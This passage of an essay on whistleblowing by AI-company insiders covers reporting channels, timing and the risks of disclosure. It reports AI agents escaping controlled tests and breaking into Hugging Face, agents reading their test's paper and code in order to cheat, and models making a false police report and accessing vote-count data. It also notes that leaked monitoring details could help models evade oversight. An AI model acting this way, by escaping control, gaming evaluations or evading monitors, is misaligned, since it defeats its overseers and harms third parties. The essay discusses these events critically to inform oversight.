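Political leaders can obstruct even a complaint that meets every condition. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence, relying on Justice Department advice, did not send it to Congress on time. Congress received it about six weeks after the officer filed it, following intense public pressure. Trump dismissed that inspector general in April 2020 and more than a dozen others in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

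The engineer shouldn't copy files as proof. Inspectors general can retrieve classified records themselves, so the engineer only needs to describe what the records contain and where they are. Committee members can question officials in private, but secrecy may prevent them from telling the public what they learn, as Ron Wyden found in 2013.

A reporter can do little to help unless part of the concern is unclassified. If the commercial version of the model makes the same mistakes, colleagues without clearances might be able to reproduce them and report them through ordinary channels. The engineer should ask a lawyer with a clearance before suggesting this, because the fact that an agency has seen the problem could itself be classified.

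### How far do the earlier cases apply to AI?

Snowden had secret court orders and Haugen had completed research, but many AI insiders mainly have forecasts. The events of 2026 have narrowed this difference, because an insider can now compare a new warning with a similar problem that has already caused trouble. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four advocacy groups against five AI companies, lists incidents involving more than one developer. They include a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to Georgia's vote-count data, both of which news reports attributed to Anthropic's models.

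AI executives are also more open about danger in general than the NSA or Facebook was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot". Forlini reports that in September, Altman asked for government help in coordinating a slowdown treaty with China. A leaked message about an executive's private worries about AI would therefore reveal little. It would also be weaker evidence of deception than Facebook's research, which contradicted the company's public reassurances.

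But a company that is honest about the general danger can still mislead the public about its own conduct. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The most valuable disclosures will probably show whether a company kept specific promises like these, by revealing who was watching a test, what they saw and when they stopped it.

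AI insiders are easier to identify than Haugen was. After the breach, OpenAI encrypted the main model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible security measure, but it leaves few suspects if someone reveals anything new about the model. AI insiders therefore have more reason than Haugen did to report confidentially to officials before going to a newspaper, and to leave out details that only one or two people know.

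Lawsuits and new laws can also come too late. The NSA's bulk collection was still running when a court ruled against it almost two years after Snowden's disclosure, so the ruling mattered. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three days after they regained access to the internet. The first warning signs had appeared in May, more than six weeks before the break-in, which was enough time for a manager to stop the tests but not for a lawsuit or a new law. When California sued in November, OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra.

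Courts and legislators can still be useful if the insider focuses on how a company tests and monitors its models, because those practices may last longer than any one model. For a danger expected next week, the insider needs someone who can stop the work immediately.

### Could disclosure make things worse?

Disclosure can cause harm, and this concern is stronger for AI than it was for Facebook's research. Published details can help attackers, and they may also reach the models themselves. OpenAI found that some of its agents had read the research paper and code behind the test they were taking and used them to work out how to cheat. A leaked description of a monitoring system could similarly help a future model avoid it.

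Rivals can benefit too, even if nobody gives them any code. If they learn that an unusual training method has worked, they know where to spend their money, and that could speed up the race the insider wants to slow down.

The most serious objection is that companies may respond by limiting what their staff can see, as Meta did after Haugen's disclosure. This could be dangerous at an AI company, because more warnings could go unnoticed if fear of leaks keeps safety teams from sharing information. One OpenAI team had noticed the agents' unauthorised internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the July security problem didn't understand what was happening.

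Insiders can mostly avoid helping attackers and rivals by leaving out technical details, which a regulator rarely needs to start an investigation. Waiting until a flaw is fixed also helps. On 6 July, OpenAI reported one flaw to the maker of the software its agents had exploited, and it published a long technical account in late August. Waiting works less well for monitoring methods, which a company may still need to keep secret from its future models, so these should stay out of the press.

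The objection about internal secrecy is harder to answer because the insider can't control how the company reacts. OpenAI doesn't blame fear of leaks in its account of the missed warnings, so more secrecy would not obviously have helped. Companies can also restrict access to model weights and training methods while letting safety staff read every incident report. Employees who see managers act on those reports have less reason to go to a journalist.

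Confidential reports to officials should provoke less secrecy than leaks to the press, but a company that expects subpoenas may still ask its lawyers to control what staff write down. The added secrecy is easier to justify when the disclosure could stop a serious danger or reveal something officials don't know than when it would only repeat what executives have already admitted.
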